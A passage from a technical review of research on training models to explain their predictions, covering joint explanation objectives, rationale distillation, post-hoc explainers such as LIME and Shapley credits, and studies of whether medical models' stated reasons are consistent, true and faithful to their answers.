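Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can understand directly. For predicting arrests, she describes a model with three rules about age and past crimes that is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin's interpretable models are usually "constrained in model form", for example to a short list of rules, so her argument does not necessarily favor joint objectives, even though they also make explanation part of the design. Self-explaining networks partly fit her description, because they add up the same weighted concepts that they report.

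A free-text explanation term imposes no such constraint. The network remains as opaque as before, but now also outputs text. Rudin's objection therefore applies to jointly trained text as well, because two sentences can't reproduce the computation of a network with millions of parameters. Rudin also distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A radiologist's sentence about consolidation explains the patient's condition, so a model trained to imitate it learns to explain that condition too.

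Interpretable models are not always available. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) offers a compromise for images. Its method extracts information from inside a trained image classifier, without changing the classifier, and uses a language model to turn that information into sentences. The explanation is post-hoc, but its content comes from the computation behind the prediction, whereas a jointly trained rationale may reflect only how doctors write.

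## Controlled experiments on accuracy and on post-hoc alternatives

Joint training doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, but it might still be worthwhile if it made predictions more accurate or explained them better than LIME and SHAP do. Measuring the effect of an explanation term on accuracy requires training the same model on the same data with and without the term. Reason2Decide beat training on labels alone by about 3 points on triage. Other experiments have found gains, losses or no effect, depending on what the explanation consists of and whether the model has to produce it before the answer.

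### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained neural networks to detect seven conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, on X-rays from the public VinDr-CXR dataset. Each condition was a separate yes-or-no task, with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive X-rays and as many negative ones. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. The explanation was a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image contributed most to the score for a class. The training objective was

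$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\text{salient area inside the boxes}}{\text{salient area}}\Big)$$

where the salient area is the most strongly highlighted half of the heatmap. If 30% of it lies inside the boxes, the explanation term is 0.7.

Faruqui and Dubey compared seven versions of the explanation term, which compute the heatmap from different outputs of the network, and four values of its weight $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1. Including the models trained only to predict, they trained 224 models. As $\lambda$ rose, the median accuracy barely changed, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more varied, so a heavily weighted explanation term seems to harm some models and have little effect on most. For fluid around the lungs, the one case they plot in detail, the term lowered peak accuracy by about 1% at $\lambda=0.25$. They did not test whether these differences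 were statistically significant.

At higher values of $\lambda$, more of the total heatmap intensity fell inside the boxes, but less of the salient area did, even though the explanation term directly rewards the second quantity. The formula may be partly responsible. It sets each pixel to 0 or 1, a step without a useful gradient, so the training program must have used an approximation that the paper doesn't describe. The target is also impossible to meet for small abnormalities. The salient area is half the image, so a box that covers a tenth of the image can contain at most a fifth of the salient area.

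Another measure counted a box as covered if at least 1% of its area was salient. Models trained only to predict did well on this measure because their heatmaps spread over much of the image. Whether the explanation term improved the heatmaps therefore depends on the measure.

### Highlighted words

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of human rationales in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*. Their models read a pathology report and identified which of 69 sites in the body a cancer came from. Specialists had marked the passages that supported the site, which averaged 14 words in reports of almost 600. The researchers added 96,679 of these passages to 87,252 training reports as separate short examples, each with its report's label. As a control, they added the same number of whole reports instead. The table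 shows results in percent on 22,012 test reports, for a standard language model and for one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

| Training data | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro F1 | Extended: accuracy | Extended: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| Reports and rationales | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |

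Of the four gains from rationales, only the 2-point rise in the extended model's macro F1 was statistically significant. Training on more reports worked better than adding rationales in every comparison, and Metzner and colleagues recommend that annotators who want accuracy label new reports rather than mark passages in old ones.

Another of their experiments suggests why the gains were so small. They deleted the marked passages from the training reports, then tested the models on complete reports. The standard model's accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 88.5% after training on complete reports, and the extended model's was 90.0% in both cases. The rest of a report evidently contains almost everything a model needs to learn the task, so pointing out the decisive passage adds little.

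When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell. The effects on individual cancers were erratic. For example, the standard model's F1 for thyroid cancer was 0 without rationales, 22.6 with 100 and 8.9 with 1,000.

Adding passages as training examples isn't a joint objective, because the model never has to mark or write a rationale. Metzner and colleagues also tried highlights as an explanation term in preliminary experiments, but performance was lower than when they added the passages as examples.

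Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested such a term on a wider range of tasks. It applies to attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each word when it processes a text. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

where the second part is low if the attention weights in the model's last layer are high for the words that people marked and low for the others. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 tasks, including detecting hate speech and judging film reviews, and ran each combination three times. The term raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as often as a coin toss would. Only 10 of these improvements were consistent across runs, and 5 of the 10 came from a single model, BERT.

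BERT's best result was in recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data, where the term improved its score by 14%, compared with only 1% on familiar topics. This fits with *Right for the Right Reasons*, which reports that penalizing a model for using the wrong features helps most when test conditions differ from training conditions. But none of the other three models improved on new topics.

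One might expect rationales to help most when they are sufficient. To test this, Kamp and colleagues calculated

$$p(y^*\mid\text{whole text})-p(y^*\mid\text{marked words})$$

for each case, where $y^*$ is the correct label. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the difference is 0.05 and the marked words are nearly sufficient. For BERT, datasets with smaller differences tended to benefit more from the attention term, but the correlation ($-0.49$) rests on six data points and is not significant. The other models showed weaker correlations or none.

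In individual cases, models tended to be right more often when the difference was large, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. This is partly because a difference of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 when it sees the whole text, which means its answer is right. They conclude that sufficiency is a poor guide to which rationales will improve a model. Metzner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they discarded insufficient rationales before training. A lenient filter raised the standard model's macro F1 from 57.1 to 58.6, while a strict one lowered the extended model's from 61.7 to 61.0.

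### Rationales in dementia prediction

Written rationales can do much more harm than highlights. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, used the health records of 42,566 people, 8,802 of whom developed dementia, to predict who would be diagnosed within five years. The records were sparse, with about 18 entries per person. A language model received each training record and its outcome, then explained why that outcome was to be expected, either freely or in numbered steps. Two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then learned to output either the label alone or the rationale followed by the label.

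Su and colleagues trained 72 models, varying the amount of training data, the learning rate and the base model. They generated predictions from each model with seven different settings for picking tokens, which gave 504 configurations, and tested them all on the same 853 people.

| Training target | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
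| Stepwise rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

Even the best configuration with rationales did worse than the median configuration without them, which scored 0.755. More data widened the gap. Increasing the training set from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples raised the mean AUROC by 0.065 for labels alone, 0.030 for free rationales and an insignificant 0.005 for stepwise ones. Su and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-50}$ for the differences in the table. These overstate the certainty because groups of seven configurations share one trained model, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

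A clinical expert who examined a sample of the rationales gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.7, apparently out of 10, for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. This counts against the obvious explanation that the rationales were poor. When Su and colleagues added five worked examples with rationales to the prompts of models they had not trained on the task, the mean AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.648. They take this as a sign that the rationales contain useful information, but the examples also contained predictions, and they did not compare them with examples that left out the rationales.

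The most informative experiment reversed the order of the output and kept the text of the free rationales the same. The table shows AUROC.

| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first removed the damage. The two orders contain the same tokens, so the cause cannot be that a long rationale outweighs the short label in the loss. The orders differ in what the model can use to predict the label. When the rationale comes first in training, the label follows text whose writer already knew the outcome, and a sentence such as "near-term risk is high" almost states the label. The model can learn to copy the label from the rationale instead of working it out from the record. In use, the model has to write the rationale without knowing the outcome,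 and a mistake there carries over to the label. Reason2Decide tries to reduce the same kind of exposure bias in its explanations.

The errors fit this account. The best model with free rationales produced 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. It often treated common risk factors, such as smoking or a high body mass index, as enough evidence for dementia. A rationale written for a known case will naturally mention such factors, but many people who never develop dementia also have them.

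Su and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction for heart disease and stroke (0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with rationales first). They trained once per format, on people from the same source population. Their result is compatible with the gains of Reason2Decide, which doesn't use a rationale when it predicts. The Clinical-R1 models reason first and still became more accurate, but through reinforcement learning on reasoning they generated without access to the answer.

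### Scrambled rationales

Two years before the dementia study, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) found in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* that rationales work better when placed after the label. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters write rationales for three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science, then trained three smaller models on them. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, the rationale was that bodybuilders typically have more strength, which could help them throw faster.

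Wadhwa and colleagues also shuffled the words of the rationales, or replaced each rationale with a few selected words. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Training target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.9 |
| Label, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 32.7 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |
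| Label, then 15 key words from the rationale | 74.2 |
| Label, then 15 words similar in meaning to the label | 64.8 |

Shuffling a rationale placed before the label reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, which averages 32% for these questions. Shuffling one placed after the label lowered accuracy by only about a point. The 15 key words that Wadhwa and colleagues selected with an attribution method worked at least as well as complete rationales. Words that merely resembled the label had no effect, so the benefit doesn't come from extra text alone.

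When a model gives the label first, its accuracy gain more likely comes from words such as "strength" and "throw", which link the question to the answer, than from reasoning. To predict these words, the model has to represent the link internally, which may also help it predict the label. The gain can't come from reasoning at the moment of answering, because the label comes first, and it probably doesn't come from learning to reason, because word order hardly matters.

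If that is right, rationales should help most when they add knowledge the model lacks. The carpet rationale in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, for example, contains the formula for area, whereas the passages that cancer specialists marked were already in the reports. But none of these experiments tested the idea directly, and Wadhwa and colleagues studied only small models and short questions. Written steps may matter more for problems that a model can't solve without them.

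A gain in accuracy is also no evidence that a model has learned to explain itself. Text such as "Faster a baseball throw to ability greater", which explains nothing to a reader, improved accuracy almost as much as coherent sentences did.

### A jointly trained explainer against LIME and Shapley credits

Few experiments compare jointly trained explanations with post-hoc ones on the same task. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, made this comparison with their rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). The RTP reads a text once, predicts its class and scores every word from 0 to 1 for its importance to each class.

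No human rationales are needed to train these scores. The training program makes two altered copies of each text, one in which the unimportant words fade into meaningless filler and one in which the important words do. It then runs both copies through the same model. For a text of class $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\big[-\log p(c\mid x_{\text{important}})\big]+\max\big(0,\;p(c\mid x_{\text{rest}})-a\big)$$

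plus penalties that favor short, continuous passages. The second part is low if the important words alone lead to the correct class. The third is zero if the remaining words give that class a probability below a small threshold $a$. The model doesn't learn to classify the altered copies. They serve only to correct the importance scores, so that the scores adapt to the classifier and not the other way round.

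Brinner and Zarrieß compared RTP with post-hoc explanations of an ordinary classifier and with several earlier rationalized models, in which a selector picks words and a predictor classifies the text from those words. They used 2,000 film reviews and 954 abstracts of papers on invasive species. To measure faithfulness, they ranked each text's words by importance and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell, first when the model received only the top words and then when it received only the remaining words. If an explanation is faithful, the first drop should be small and the second large. They averaged each result over 19 cutoffs, from the top 5% to the top 95%.

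| Method | Reviews: F1 | Top words only | Top words removed | Abstracts: F1 | Top words only | Top words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.5 | 0.005 | 0.603 | 77.6 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
| Shapley credits | 96.5 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 77.6 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Selector, predictor | 93.0 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 75.3 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Selector, two predictors | 95.5 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 70.3 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
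| RTP | 97.5 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 77.7 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

(In the model with two predictors, the second tries to classify the text from the words that the selector left out, which pushes the selector to leave out nothing important.)

Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that post-hoc explanations were more faithful than those of the earlier rationalized models. When words were removed from film reviews, all six post-hoc methods produced drops of at least 0.478, and none of the earlier rationalized models exceeded 0.354. The evidence from abstracts is less clear, because the model with two predictors beat LIME on both measures and the simple selector had the best result of all when the model was given only the top words.

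This is surprising, since a predictor that sees only the selected words can't use anything else. One possible reason is that the methods explain different classifiers. A predictor trained on excerpts has already seen inputs with missing words, so its confidence may fall less when the test removes words, regardless of how good the explanation is. The score then partly measures the classifier's robustness.

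RTP did best when the test removed the top words, but its lead over Shapley credits on film reviews was small. On the abstracts, Shapley credits did better when the test kept only the top words. RTP has an advantage in these tests because it trains on almost the same two quantities that they measure. Shapley credits have a similar advantage, as Brinner and Zarrieß point out, because they too depend on what happens when words are removed. RTP is also faster, since it explains a prediction in one pass through the model, while Shapley credits need hundreds.

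RTP classified slightly better than the ordinary model on both datasets. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this difference to variation between training runs. The other rationalized models in the table scored 1 to 7 points lower than the ordinary model.

They also measured how well the scores matched passages that people had marked, with 1 being a perfect match. On film reviews, RTP reached 0.567 and Shapley credits 0.442. A post-hoc method called MaRC reached only 0.428, but a separate network trained to imitate MaRC reached 0.565. The advantage in matching human judgment therefore seems to come mostly from learning to explain many texts at once, which averages out the errors in single explanations, and much less from training the explainer jointly with the classifier.

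### An explainer linked to the prediction

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) compared two ways to generate written explanations. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and gave their reasons, and the system had to predict each person's judgment and reason. In the post-hoc version, a T5 model received the two sentences, a description of the person and the classifier's probabilities as text. In the linked version, it also received the classifier's internal state, converted into a form T5 can process.

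| Version | Macro F1 of labels | ROUGE-L | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Linked | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

The last two columns compare the explanations with ones people wrote. The differences are small and come from 50 test items and four annotators, without significance tests. For one annotator, the linked explanations were less similar in meaning to the human-written ones than the post-hoc explanations were.

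Sarumi and colleagues also write that modeling explanations improved classification compared with an earlier system without explanations, which had a macro F1 of 70.5. The explanations can't have caused the improvement, because the classifier's parameters stayed frozen while the linked explainer trained, and in the post-hoc version no gradient could pass from the explainer to the classifier. Changes to the classifier or its decision thresholds are more likely causes.

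For the same reason, the linked version is a post-hoc explainer with access to the model's internals, not a joint objective. That access could make explanations more faithful, but the scores measure only how closely the explanations resemble human ones. The post-hoc explainer could reproduce its prompt too directly. One of its explanations ends by listing the three probabilities it had received.

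### Training models that are easier to explain

If a model is too non-linear for LIME to explain, one remedy is to train the model differently and keep LIME. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, do this with a method called ExpO, short for explanation-based optimization. For each training example, the program picks $m$ random points $x'_j$ nearby, runs the model $f$ on them and fits a linear function $g$ to the outputs. The error of this fit becomes a penalty:

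$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-g(x'_j)\big)^2$$

For $f(x)=x^2$ at the points 2, 3 and 4, the outputs are 4, 9 and 16. The best straight line gives 3.67, 9.67 and 15.67, so the penalty is $0.22\gamma$. A model that is linear in this region has zero penalty, even if it curves elsewhere.

ExpO reduced the error of post-hoc explanations on new data by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. It also lowered prediction error on three regression datasets and left it about the same on the others. A workshop version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), gives the same minimum of 25% for a medical classification task. In one house-price example, LIME gave weight to all 11 features of an ordinary model but to only 7 features of the ExpO model. Plumb and colleagues also asked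 people to change a model's prediction using its explanations. Participants found this easier with the ExpO model and preferred that model.

An ExpO model was considerably more accurate than a self-explaining network, though its explanations were slightly worse. When Plumb and colleagues raised $\gamma$ until the two models were equally accurate, the ExpO model's explanations were much better.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, start from a different complaint. Two post-hoc methods often disagree about which features matter, and a user has no good way to choose between them. Their method, PEAR (post hoc explainer agreement regularization), rewards a model during training if two explainers agree on it. In effect, it minimizes

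$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists of feature scores, $p$ is the correlation between the scores and $s$ the correlation between their ranks. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.) The two explainers have to be differentiable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the input gradient and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

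The experiments with PEAR used three datasets, about bank customers, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, PEAR raised the share of feature pairs that the two explainers used in training ranked in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, PEAR lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Accuracy fell further as $\lambda$ rose, but all the models remained more accurate than a linear one.

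Explainers can agree and still be wrong, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its five most important features in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with PEAR. This suggests that the explainers did not reach agreement by becoming uninformative, but it doesn't show that they ranked the real features correctly. PEAR also made the models more linear, but that can't fully explain why the explainers agreed more, because an ordinary penalty on large parameters made models similarly linear and barely improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with PEAR.

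Unlike LIME or SHAP alone, ExpO and PEAR require retraining the model. But they allow a cleaner comparison than RTP does, because the explainer and the type of model stay the same, so any improvement in the explanations must come from the training.

### Comparing explanations of different models

A joint objective changes the classifier along with the explanation, so it is hard to compare fairly with a post-hoc method. Brinner and Zarrieß could have calculated Shapley credits for RTP's own classifier as well as for the ordinary one. Any difference in the deletion tests would then have been due to the explanations alone, because both would have described the same predictions. Without this comparison, RTP's results show that a jointly trained system can compete with an ordinary classifier plus a post-hoc explainer, but not which method explains a given classifier better.

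There is also no common scale for explanation quality. A 25% better linear fit, 23 points more agreement between explainers and a larger drop after deleting words are different quantities, measured on different data against different baselines. Even within one experiment, measures can move in opposite directions, as the heatmap measures did. Averaging such results would not show whether joint training produces better explanations in general. Of these comparisons between training methods, only the one by Plumb and colleagues had people use the explanations for a task, and that task was not medical.

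## Tests of logical consistency

Many studies grade explanations by their logical consistency, but researchers use the term for four different properties:

- Coherence: the steps of an explanation don't contradict each other.
- Rationale-prediction consistency: the explanation supports the answer that the model gave.
- Stability: the model gives the same explanation whenever it receives the same case.
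- Factual accuracy: each step is true of the patient and of medicine.

The earache note shows how these differ. The caller's pain is 8 out of 10, ibuprofen has brought little relief, and the nurse recommends seeing a doctor within four hours. Here are three invented outputs.

| Explanation | Recommendation | Coherent | Supports the recommendation | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pain is severe and ibuprofen has not relieved it. Such pain needs a doctor within hours." | Home care | Yes | No | Yes |
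| "The pain is mild. Mild ear pain can wait at home." | Home care | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The pain is severe. The pain is mild. Ibuprofen has not helped, so a doctor should look within hours." | Within four hours | No | Yes | No |

Stability isn't in the table because measuring it takes several runs. It is also different from correctness. A model that calls the pain mild every time is perfectly stable but wrong. Another model might cite the pain score in one run and the failed ibuprofen in the next, and be right both times.

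True statements can't contradict each other, so an explanation with only true steps is coherent. But a coherent explanation can still contain false steps, so the logic-tree model's reward for valid steps could not guarantee that they were true.

### Recovering the recommendation from the reason

In Reason2Decide-C, Hasan and colleagues changed the second stage of training in two ways to make the model less likely to ignore its own recommendation when writing a reason.

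One change concerns when the model has to explain its own prediction instead of the nurse's recommendation. The program first computes the model's confidence,

$$c(x)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},x)\Big)$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in the predicted recommendation. It then puts the prediction into the explanation prompt with probability

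$$f_t\cdot\sigma\big(10\,(c(x)-\tau)\big)$$

where $f_t$ rises to 0.9 on the old schedule and $\tau$ is the model's recent average confidence. If $\tau$ is 0.8 and $f_t$ is 0.9, a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 enters the prompt 66% of the time, and one with a confidence of 0.5 only 4% of the time. The model therefore seldom practises justifying a guess it was unsure of with a reason written for the nurse's recommendation, though confident mistakes still get through.

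The other change is a cycle. The model writes a reason $\tilde r$, receives it in place of the note, and has to recover the recommendation $\tilde y$ that the explanation prompt contained:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=-\log P(\tilde y\mid \text{predict: }\tilde r)$$

Picking a single word has no gradient, so the program passes on a weighted blend of possible words at each position and moves the blend closer to a single word as training proceeds. The cycle loss can then change how the model generates explanations as well as how it interprets them. "Requires timely medical evaluation" has a high loss because it fits several recommendations, while "needs a doctor within hours" has a low loss. The cycle loss is added to the usual prediction and explanation losses with a weight of 0.1.

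Hasan and colleagues define consistency as the share of cases in which the model, given only its own reason, repeats the prediction it made from the note. They define sufficiency as the share in which it predicts the correct label from that reason alone. They also measured sufficiency using the reference rationales. The triage results follow, in percent except for macro F1.

| Parameters | Method | Macro F1 | Consistency | Sufficiency | Correct label from reference rationale |
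|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | Distilling Step-by-Step | 52.7 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| 77 million | Reason2Decide | 55.9 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| 77 million | Reason2Decide-C | 56.3 | 81.3 | 55.1 | 77.9 |
| 250 million | Distilling Step-by-Step | 53.3 | 45.5 | 40.4 | 50.1 |
| 250 million | Reason2Decide | 59.9 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 46.6 |
| 250 million | Reason2Decide-C | 60.3 | 86.3 | 59.4 | 82.9 |

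Consistency about doubled and sufficiency rose by about 20 points, while macro F1 barely changed. In at least 26% of cases, the smaller Reason2Decide-C model's reason led back to its own recommendation, but that recommendation was wrong, meaning it differed from the nurse's. This lower bound is the model's consistency minus its sufficiency.

The last column suggests that much of the gain comes from better predictions from rationales rather than better rationales. The older systems were trained to predict from notes, but not from rationales. Even when given a reference rationale written to explain the correct recommendation, the smaller Reason2Decide model predicted that recommendation only 41.5% of the time. It could therefore fail the consistency test even when its rationale was good.

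The problem is extreme on DDXPlus, a set of structured cases with 49 possible diagnoses. All the trained models had a macro F1 above 99, but the larger Reason2Decide model recovered the right diagnosis from only 2.6% of the reference rationales, about the rate expected from guessing. Reason2Decide-C recovered it from 99.2%, and consistency rose from 2.4% to 99.5%. We can learn little from this increase about the text the older system wrote. The reference rationales may also name the disease, in which case a model can recover the diagnosis by copying the name. MedReason, a set of multiple-choice questions, is the only dataset for which Hasan and colleagues describe hiding the answer, and consistency there reached just 24.6%. MedReason is also harder because the possible answers change from question to question. On yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, consistency rose from 64.8% to 96.4% and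 sufficiency from 64.0% to 87.7%.

Comparing consistency with the LLM judges' scores separates reading explanations from writing them more clearly. The judges again rated how well each triage reason supported the prediction, without seeing the patient's note. For the smaller model, Reason2Decide-C raised the average score from 4.74 to 4.86 out of 5 with one judge and from 4.18 to 4.44 with a larger one. When Hasan and colleagues removed the cycle, consistency fell to 41.7%, but the judges' scores were 4.90 and 4.44, no lower than with the full method. When they removed the confidence rule instead, consistency stayed at 69.6% and the scores fell to 4.78 and 4.19. The cycle therefore produced most of the gain in consistency but did not measurably improve the judges' ratings.

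The model also got much better at reading reference rationales that it had not written, so its own reasons are not simply in a private code. But showing that they are clearer than the older system's would require the same independent reader to predict recommendations from both. Hasan and colleagues did not run that test, and no clinician rated the reasons.

### Better answers, worse steps

A reason can lead reliably to an answer and still be false. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether individual reasoning steps were true before and after distillation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote two worked solutions for each of 10,178 MedQA training questions, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was trained to imitate them. Before and after this training, Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,273 test questions 64 times, and its most frequent answer was scored. Accuracy rose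 from 74.7% to 84.1%, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

Jiang and colleagues audited one solution per question by splitting it into steps and having another language model, Kimi-K2.6, label each step correct, wrong or uncertain. Kimi-K2.6 was given only the question, the correct answer and that step, and was instructed to ignore tone. Excluding uncertain steps, it labelled 30.6% of the small model's steps wrong before distillation and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the steps in DeepSeek's own solutions. On one question, both versions of the small model chose the right option, but the distilled version's solution confused an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate.

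A single false claim is enough to flag a step, so the 50.3% figure does not mean that half of all claims were false. The audit measures factual accuracy but not coherence, because the judge assessed each step in isolation and could not detect contradictions between steps.

Answers can improve while the steps get worse because a modest shift in votes can change the majority answer, and checking the option letter does not check the medical claims that led to it. Distillation corrected 159 majority answers and made 40 correct ones wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the runner-up among the untrained model's 64 answers. Keeping only solutions with correct answers, a common way to clean training data, would not solve the problem. The share of flagged steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions that both versions got right in the audited solution.

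Two clinical experts labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found errors in 22.8% of the original model's steps and 35.8% of the distilled model's. The other found errors in 23.7% and 36.6%, so both gaps were about 13 points. The experts agreed on 81.6% of the steps. Their labels are the best evidence in the audit because they don't depend on a language model's medical knowledge.

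Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the gap depended on how they measured it. The gap was 14.2 points when the judge did not see the correct answer. It was 18.6 points when Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the original model's steps as smooth prose and the distilled model's as a numbered outline, so the distilled model's more fluent style doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from training solutions that were written to fit a known answer. When DeepSeek kept getting a question wrong, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. This produced only 870 of the 20,356 solutions (4.3%), but retraining without them cut the gap on 500 questions by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. That is a large effect for so few examples, although they trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. These solutions can't be the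 main cause of the gap, because a weaker teacher needed the answer for 11.0% of its solutions, yet its student's flagged steps rose only to 41.1%.

The effect depends on the student. The table shows results on 500 questions with one solution each, in percent.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged steps before | Flagged steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
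| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Mistral-7B, the weakest model at the start, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lacked basic competence, which the solutions supplied, whereas a more capable student learns to sound like an expert without knowing enough to get each claim right. Mistral's improvement is less certain than it appears, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of its steps after distillation and almost none before. If all of those were errors, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation.

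Training on written reasoning doesn't always have this drawback. On school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the share of flagged steps barely changed (9.2% before training and 8.6% after).

### Agreement between runs

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) argue in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that a model's reasons don't deserve more trust because it gives the same answer every time. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions ten times each and named the clinical concepts behind their answers. The wording of a model's reasoning was fairly similar from run to run, with average similarities between 0.66 and 0.89, but the lists of concepts overlapped by 3 to 13%. Pairs of different models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared 9% of their concepts. Differences in wording may explain some of the low overlap, if "severe pain" and "pain of 8 out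 of 10" count as different concepts.

Bolla and colleagues then removed each cited concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and it tended to fall as a model repeated its answer more often (correlation of −0.47). They conclude that accuracy and agreement between runs are misleading signs of faithfulness, since a model may use a stable shortcut and make up its reasons afterwards.

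Random variation between runs could also explain this pattern. Suppose a triage model recommends a doctor within four hours in 60% of runs and home care in the other 40%, whatever the note says about ibuprofen. Any two runs will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so deleting the ibuprofen would seem to change the recommendation about half the time. For a model that gives one recommendation in 95% of runs and the other in 5%, the figure would be 9.5%. Neither model uses the ibuprofen, but the unstable one appears five times as faithful. Wrong answers are often unstable, so they would score higher for the same reason.

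A control for this problem would ask the model the same question again without removing anything. Bolla and colleagues report no such control, but they did run a similar check by testing paraphrases that kept every clinical detail.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answer changed after removing a cited concept (%) | Answer changed after a paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 25 | 16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72 | 28 | 30 |
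| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 82 | 33 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83 | 13 | 14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 87 | 23 | 10 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55 | 28 | 51 |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had called important. Removal had clearly more effect only for the DeepSeek model and MedGemma. Some removals are also hard to interpret. In the worked example, two of the three concepts counted as driving the answer are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, but neither appears in the printed case summary, so it's unclear what Bolla and colleagues deleted.

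The test can also miss concepts that a model uses. If severe pain and failed ibuprofen are each enough for a four-hour recommendation, deleting only one won't change the recommendation, even if the model uses both. So 23.3% is a poor estimate of how many cited concepts the models used. The small overlap between lists of concepts is better evidence that a model can give the same answer again for a different reason.

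### Matching answers and reasons on mammograms

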